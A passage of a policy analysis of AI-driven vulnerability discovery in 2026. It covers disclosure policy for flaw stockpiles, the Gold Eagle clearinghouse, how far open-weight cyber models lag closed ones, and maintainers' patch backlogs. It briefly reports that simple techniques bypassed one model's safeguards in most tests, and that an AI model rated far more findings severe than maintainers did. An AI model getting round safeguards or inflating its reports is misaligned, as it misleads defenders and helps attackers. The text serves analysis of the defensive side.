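Even at the lowest rate, others will probably find at least one flaw in a stockpile within a year. Suppose an agency holds 40 flaws, in line with Healey's "dozens", and others find each one independently of the rest. At 5.7%, the chance that they find at least one in a year is about 90%. At 20%, the agency should expect them to find eight.

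Neither study measured exactly what the board needs to know. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits that professionals had chosen to keep. The flaws behind these may be harder to find than ordinary bugs, but the study could count a rediscovery only when it became public. If Russian or Chinese intelligence found one of the flaws and said nothing, the flaw still counted as private. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to software makers, which cover many flaws that no spy agency would want, and their method also misses secret discoveries. The true rediscovery rate for a stockpile could therefore be higher than RAND's estimate without reaching 20%. The calculation also leaves out theft, which, unlike rediscovery, can expose every flaw in a stockpile at once.

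### Why AI should make secrets shorter

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that AI is moving the search for flaws from sparse to dense sampling. When a few experts each study small parts of a large program, they rarely look in the same place. Suppose ten other groups search a program, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 18%. If AI raises each group's chance to 20%, the combined chance is 89%. Groups using the same model may also search in similar ways, so they will tend to find the same flaws and overlook the same ones.

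Results from 2026 suggest that the overlap is already large. In the November test of published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, so at least 70.9% were found by both. Published flaws may be easier to find than the ones agencies keep, and both models come from Anthropic, so the figure can't be used as a rediscovery rate for a government stockpile. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that two searchers seldom find the same flaws.

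American officials are also planning for duplicate reports. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, guidance from CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lists "deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" among the functions of a new government clearinghouse. Nobody appears to have published a count of the duplicates, which would be simple and very useful.

A flaw's long survival before 2026 is weak evidence that it will stay hidden much longer, because AI models can now find old flaws. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and anyone with a comparable model can now repeat the search for a modest sum.

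Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, argues that faster discovery is likely to weaken an intelligence agency's case for keeping a flaw secret, since attackers are more likely to find it and the agency can expect fewer months of use. An agency with its own cyber model can also replace a disclosed flaw more easily. It might respond by disclosing sooner, or by using each flaw more aggressively before somebody else finds it. Joyce argued in 2017 that American disclosures would seldom fix flaws that adversaries also knew about. That argument has lost much of its force if, as he wrote in April, exploit development has "gone exponential" (Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*).

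### From one flaw to thousands

*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had identified 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source projects by July. About 91% of the flaws reviewers had checked were real. It also cites Epoch AI's count of roughly 1,500 serious vulnerabilities published in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

If an agency's own model produced 6,202 zero-days in a year, a board that met monthly would have to decide on about 517 at each meeting. At ten minutes per flaw, each meeting would last about 86 hours. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, therefore call for changes to the process Daniel once ran. A board could keep up by making disclosure automatic unless an agency asks for an exception within a few days, and by limiting how many exceptions each agency may hold at once. The limit would force an agency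 to disclose its less useful flaws to keep the best ones secret, so the board would not have to study them all.

Officials or companies deciding whether to sell a cyber model could ask nearly the same questions as the board, but the board's pace is much less suited to those decisions.

| What the board asks about a flaw | What a seller or regulator could ask about a model |
|---|---|
| How widely do people use the product? | How much widely used software can the model break into? |
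| How likely are attackers to discover the flaw? | How soon will attackers have a comparable model? |
| Will enough users install a patch to outweigh what it teaches attackers? | Will customers repair enough flaws to outweigh the attacks that leaks and misuse make possible? |
| Could the agency get the same benefit another way? | Would a weaker model, or results-only access, serve the customer as well? |
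| How would disclosure affect relations with other countries? | Which countries' defenders would the seller leave out? |

The comparison is weaker on what happens after the decision. When an agency discloses a flaw, the maker can issue a patch that removes it. When a model is sold, each customer can keep using it to search for flaws and must decide what to do with those it finds. Approving the sale doesn't determine how those flaws will be handled, so a government needs rules for them too, including the ones its own agencies find. Under the charter, any new zero-day that the NSA found with Mythos should go to the board unless an exemption applied.

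### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a separate channel for flaws that AI finds. It directed the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry", working with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists three tasks: coordinating who scans which software, finding and confirming flaws, and deciding which repairs come first.

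The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it had begun accepting reports. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, it works within VINCE, the platform CISA already used for coordinated disclosure, and helps staff sort the growing number of reports. If five companies report the same flaw, the maintainer could receive one confirmed report instead of five, but would still have to write the patch.

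Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. At the launch, the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive reports, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). Thieves could target Gold Eagle as well as the AI companies' own lists of unfixed flaws, but a central list would combine findings from many companies.

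The NSA's role creates another problem that the equities process does not solve. The 2017 charter treats a flaw as publicly known once its maker is aware of it, and it excludes from review researchers' findings that are meant for rapid disclosure. The board would therefore never review most flaws that companies send to Gold Eagle. If the NSA could see the reports, the charter would not stop it from using a flaw during the weeks or months before users install the patch. Critics suspect China's reporting rule of allowing much the same thing, although American companies can decline to take part. The government could reassure them by barring agencies from using submitted flaws in attacks and letting an outside auditor check the access records.

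## How long a restriction delays rivals and attackers

In April, Anthropic expected other companies to match Claude Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI matched it in about three weeks on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Open-weight models, which attackers can download and run without anyone monitoring them, took five to seven months, depending on the test.

### GPT-5.5, three weeks later

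UK AISI gives models 95 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Another recent model from each company scored about 20 points lower, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated network intrusion. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, since two models that each had a 25% chance per attempt would get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons.

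According to The Decoder, UK AISI thinks AI models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, Anthropic could not slow OpenAI down by restricting its own model.

Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already on general sale. Within 23 days of Anthropic's restriction, the skill had reached a second company, OpenAI, which also tried to control it. The restriction may have given defenders more than 23 days, because attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

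### The Five Eyes warning and Kimi K3

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for AI models specialised for cyberattacks. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) summarised the warning as saying that such models were only months away. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users, and that the agencies were right.

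Tests the following month suggested that this was premature. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and awards credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code.

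Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best open-weight model of June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was clearest at the final stage, where the best models ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 did so on none. Zero successes in 41 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, but not with one near half.

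Kimi K3 did somewhat better at moving through a network. It completed the simulation The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. By then, the best two closed models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The simulation has a deliberate route through the network, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but recorded no verified successes on the laboratory's harder set of tasks.

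The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They did not have to do this for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits. An attacker choosing between Kimi K3 and the public version of a stronger American model would have had to weigh Kimi K3's lower skill against its far fewer refusals.

### The gap in months

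UK AISI also measures the lag in time, as the months between an open-weight model's release and that of the earlier closed model whose results it matches. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier, including February's Claude Opus 4.6, but on simulated networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute trusts the network result less because it used fewer simulations. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6.

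Opus 4.6 was nearly useless at writing exploits unaided, so the July estimate left open how long open-weight developers would take to match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Some evidence came in August, when Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026).

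Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treated GLM-5.3 as the end of the head start, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in attackers' hands. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had its own decision to justify, so outside estimates of GLM-5.3's ability matter, and they are a little lower. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of around February, before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model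 but still behind the leaders.

GLM-5.3 does seem much better than Opus 4.6 at building exploits, though. Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to exploit known Firefox flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and compromised six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 of computing. The set-ups differed, so the two results can't be compared directly. Together with the other tests, they suggest that GLM-5.3 has the exploit-building ability that set Mythos Preview apart, probably in a weaker form.

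Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest network. Anthropic has released stronger models since June, and UK AISI judges that the lag has "broadly held".

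| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag | Kind of test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | Short tasks | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | Simulated networks | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Combined index | Barry |
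| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months | Simulated networks with stronger defences | UK AISI |

Even if open-weight models stay five months behind the leading companies' models, the danger can grow, because attackers get each improvement five months later.

### How the capability spreads

Independent progress was enough for OpenAI, and it may explain much of Moonshot's advance too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The announcement advertises coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Moonshot went from a model that failed at every full V8 exploit in July to one that matched Mythos 5 at network intrusion in October, without training a new base model. That is strikingly fast, although the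 two tests measure different skills.

Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, is another route. The White House and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of using it on American models. A White House memorandum in April said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models rarely write exploits, so their answers contain few to learn from. If so, restricting the strongest cyber models slows this route. But Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that distilled models are always weaker, citing the security skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

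If someone stole the model's weights, the head start would end at once, but no theft of a leading cyber model's weights appears to have become public. Customers never hold the weights, so preventing theft depends mainly on the seller's security.

Publishing a model's weights legally gives everyone the same access that a thief would get by stealing them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented this as a challenge to restricted access of the kind used for Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were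 public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models criminals can run privately matter more than a stronger model they can't get. Cost is no obstacle. UK AISI estimates that a long attempt to hack a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it matched. Hardware is more of an obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, which would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most attackers would have to rent the machines, and rental companies could check their customers, although many small companies compete for the business.

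Lambert, whose estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag the Stimson Center cited, has become less comfortable with the cyber risks of open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he asks whether a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October marks the point when those risks became real. The disclosures alone can't show that open-weight models were responsible, because defenders were also finding flaws with closed models.

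### A small model in a good harness

The remaining route doesn't require a new model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that hacking ability comes from the model and its harness together, so a government or company that withholds one model controls only part of the danger.

To test this, the researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities of different kinds and some harmless code that looks suspicious. They searched it with copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. In the full pipeline, pattern-matching rules flagged risky lines for the copies to examine. The pipeline then ran the program on inputs the researchers had written by hand and on variations the model suggested, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. It found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes.

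The researchers then removed the pattern rules, the handwritten inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model now pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and named the type of flaw correctly for only one. None of the inputs it wrote made the program crash, so it found no flaws by the stricter measure.

This shows that a test score can reflect the harness far more than the model. It is much weaker evidence that attackers can do without a strong model. Ordinary security tools, namely pattern rules and handwritten inputs, accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the only find credited to the model's reading of the code duplicated another component's work. The test program was tiny, and the researchers had planted its flaws themselves and revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. Riegler and colleagues admit all this and base their case on the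 difference between the two configurations. But they used only one size of model, so they can't say how much a stronger one would have found alone. In Anthropic's V8 test, every model used the same harness and only Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, which suggests that the model does matter.

A second experiment, by another group, is more worrying. AgentFlow is a system that automatically rewrites a harness and keeps the changes that help. Its developers noted that the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked harness it ran in. They then ran AgentFlow with an open-weight model on a real web browser. It found ten zero-days, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer.

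Nobody had planted these flaws, so this study avoids the main weakness of the smaller one. But the search used 192 specialised chips for a week, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $65,000, which an intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang could afford but most amateurs could not.

The result also affects the lag in months. A model with public weights can become more dangerous long after release, when somebody writes a better harness for it. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the American government, likewise warns in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

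### What restraint can delay

Riegler and colleagues concede that restrictions delay rivals and attackers, but they think the delay applies to particular exploits against particular products, and that hacking ability in general has already spread. Their main example of that spread, GPT-5.5, is a poor one because OpenAI kept its own controls on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after they made the argument, is a better example.

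They also consider the objection that building a good harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models still stops the typical attacker. They reply that governments worry most about states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. This reply is convincing about intelligence services, but less so about people with no security training, who could not build exploits before models like Mythos Preview and whom a restriction would still delay by a few months.

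The delay was long enough for some repairs in 2026. The first Glasswing partners had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A flaw they reported on the first day could complete the full 135 days of coordinated disclosure about a week before that release. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better marker of when the delay ended, the first partners had about seven months and the later group about five.

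No seller alone controls how long this delay lasts. Anthropic's restriction would have achieved very little if OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 without safeguards in April, and it stopped protecting against a given level of ability once a Chinese developer published weights at that level. A restriction also can't hold back general progress in coding or withdraw a harness that is already public. It can keep the strongest exploit-writing ability from unskilled attackers for some months, and deny rivals the model outputs they would need to copy it.

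A shorter lag would quickly weaken the case for restriction. If it fell to two months, open-weight models would catch up before most maintainers had finished one round of disclosure, and holding back a model would mainly inconvenience defenders. The case would grow stronger if Chinese developers started keeping their best cyber models closed, or extended Z.ai's two-week pause to several months. Faster patching would also strengthen it, because defenders could fix more during the same delay. UK AISI could make changes in the lag easier to track by testing each new open-weight model in the best public harness as well as its own, and by retesting old models when a better harness appears.

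## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

A delay helps defenders only if they use it to get fixes onto people's machines. AI greatly sped up the search for flaws in 2026 but helped much less with the steps that follow.

### From a finding to an installed fix

Once a model has flagged a possible flaw, people still have to check it, rank it, patch it and install the patch.

AI helps most at the start of security work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of the firm's open-source repair scheme with OpenAI. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

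Sorting the findings is harder to automate. Simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports, but a model can't judge a flaw's severity well without knowing what the project promises to protect. Trail of Bits found that models with no guidance rated everything critical, and that one project's written security policy greatly reduced false alarms.

Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can also cost far more than running it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, cites an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, the engineers' time to review them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes. Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, finds that assessing a report takes hours to days, but the fix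 is usually quick once his team has confirmed a flaw.

Repairs can be fast when the reports are good and the maintainers are available. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, and its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

### How much Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. It gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

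| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the firms' review, so the stages don't form a simple sequence. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports had gone through the firms. Some of the remaining confirmed findings were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

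Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. In May, Anthropic said they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%. It expected many more patches because most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period. Five months later the share was no higher, although the two figures cover different severities and many of the November reports were also recent. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

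*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September. That number has since risen by about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws, though some may not need a fix.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, is harsher in a later assessment. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares only the 217 fixes in Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings with all 37,966 candidates. This makes the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The ledger also seems to lag behind the repairs, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published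 vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

VulnCheck misreads roughly 1,650 duplicates as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed. Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of the downside of delay.

The 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic calls real include duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could at least make its dashboard and ledger agree.

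Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They relied on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, and did not have to wait for volunteers to respond.

### Firefox and Linux

Firefox is the best documented success. In February Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, and Mozilla fixed all of them in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

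Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and more than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects can call on that many people. Mozilla also built its own system for running the AI models, sorting their findings and tracking the fixes, so its engineers received bug reports with working test cases.

The count of high-severity Firefox flaws overstates how many ways there were to take over a user's computer, because an attacker usually has to combine several. The models repeatedly tried a known method of escaping the browser's sandbox and failed, because Mozilla had already changed the design to block that whole kind of attack.

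One Firefox fix seems to have stopped several attacks. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to find a Firefox flaw, and Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on it. OpenAI also found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of programmers introducing them.

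OpenAI's count of Linux exploits that raise an ordinary user's privileges grew from 24 in June to 948 in November. Between those months, Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*, reported more than 400 related flaws in an operating system kernel that OpenAI did not name. Anthropic's dashboard publicly lists two Linux flaws, both of high severity. These figures count the flaws and exploits found, so they do not show how many Linux users are safer.

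Linux's maintainers are also fixing more vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities, while version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Most were minor or in obsolete parts of the system. The maintainers removed some of that old code, including support for ISDN, a largely abandoned kind of digital telephone line. Deleting unused code often takes less work than fixing it, because it also removes flaws that nobody has found yet.

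The numbers from OpenAI's repair scheme with Trail of Bits are smaller but more clearly linked to fixes. In the first week, engineers proposed 64 code changes to 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, and maintainers closed 19 of them with a fix. Some of the changes improved testing or added features, so they shouldn't all count as security repairs.

### What maintainers receive

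For much of 2025, AI-written reports of invented flaws wasted maintainers' time. The curl project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 because of them. The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI reports became common. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

Better reports can mean more work, because maintainers can't dismiss them quickly. Stenberg later wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each takes five hours to assess, thirty reports a month would take 150 hours, close to a full-time job, and would yield about five vulnerabilities at April's confirmation rate. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week.

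Linux has had a similar increase in security reports. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer Willy Tarreau, who said the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Tarreau also began seeing duplicates every day, where two people had used AI tools to find the same bug.

Other projects still receive many bad submissions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects were affected most and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern.

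In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects an optional scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of the first 34 published reports on curl, its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. They therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they assessed, which is better than curl's usual rate but far below 94.2%. A security firm may confirm that a program misbehaves without knowing, as the maintainers do, that the manual warns against using it that way.

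*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This filtering moves much of the work from volunteers to paid staff.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose AI systems and researchers confirm 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 600. The backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. Slower discovery or faster repair would shrink the backlog, but only faster repair removes more flaws from the software.

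| Flaws found each month | Flaws fixed each month | Known but unfixed after six months | Left unfound by the slower search | Total still in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 800 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slower discovery gives maintainers a more manageable workload and leaves a shorter list of unfixed flaws for a thief to steal. But if attackers have comparable models, they can find the flaws that defenders chose not to look for.

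A backlog is much less dangerous if maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. Suppose 513 of the 1,000 monthly flaws are truly serious, in line with the maintainers' ratings of Anthropic's findings. Maintainers who could fix 600 flaws a month could fix all 513 if they knew which ones they were. Now suppose they rely on the model's ratings, which mark 915 flaws as serious, including all 513. If they chose 600 of those at random, they would fix about 336 serious flaws and leave 177. After six months, more than 1,000 serious flaws would be waiting, despite the same number of repairs.

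### What a patch tells attackers

A patch shows attackers which code was wrong, and AI can now do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Mozilla's Firefox fixes.

Fixes for open-source software often appear in public code before users can get them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that programmers have fixed in a project's main code but not in a version people have installed. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can also build exploits from other public clues. If so, keeping a flaw private until the official announcement protects users less than it used to.

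Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has called AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. Linux's rules now tell people to report such bugs straight to the relevant maintainers and treat them as public. Treating them as public avoids duplicate work and makes sense when anyone can repeat the search. It is riskier for a project that can't fix bugs quickly, because it alerts attackers who hadn't looked for them.

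Attackers were getting faster before the 2026 models arrived. According to Mandiant, Google's security business, the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

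How quickly patches are installed matters a great deal. Suppose half the remaining unpatched machines get the fix every 32 days. Attackers who start on day five would find about 90% of machines still exposed. If AI let them start on day one, they would find 98% exposed, which is only slightly worse. If half the remaining machines were updated every three days instead, only about 31% would still be exposed on day five.

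The people who install updates have more to do as well. A November bulletin, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists 318 fixes for the business software company Atlassian and 204 for Chrome. One Chrome update installs all its fixes together, so the workload depends more on the number of updates than on the number of flaws. More frequent releases mean more updates to test. Stenberg (2026) reports that curl brought a release forward to 14 October because of one significant flaw, and included fixes for 21 less serious ones.

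### Attacks in 2026

Most public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from individual cases, which can't show how common it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in February that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI tools to assist in real operations, citing analyses by AI companies. Those companies can see misuse of their own products but not of open-weight models that attackers run privately.

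In the cases so far, AI has mostly done familiar work with fewer people. The espionage group exposed in November 2025 and the JadePuffer ransomware operation both used AI to do things skilled people could already do. AI makes such attacks cheaper and allows more of them, which can do great harm even without any new kind of flaw.

Attackers would gain a newer ability if they used AI to find and exploit zero-days they could not have found before. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. That is encouraging, but the count covers only flaws found by a defender's model, so it excludes any that attackers discovered themselves. It also misses attacks that went unnoticed, and it doesn't show whether attackers used AI or whether a patch was already available.

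Investigators could distinguish attacks on patched flaws from zero-day attacks by recording whether a patch existed when each attack began. If most of the growth in attacks came from patched flaws, installing patches faster would help most. If it came from zero-day attacks, defenders would need to search more of their own software for flaws before attackers find them.

### People the repairs don't reach

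ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how hospitals, banks and utilities can use Mythos through their security vendors' tools. Someone still has to approve changes and install updates, though, and small firms and hospitals often don't have enough staff to do this.

Some devices may never receive a fix. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, including in cars, televisions, printers and kitchen equipment. A repair to curl makes a television safer only if the manufacturer issues an update. The owner of a device that no longer gets updates may be worse off after the repair, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch while the device still has it. The owner can only replace the device or disconnect it from the network.

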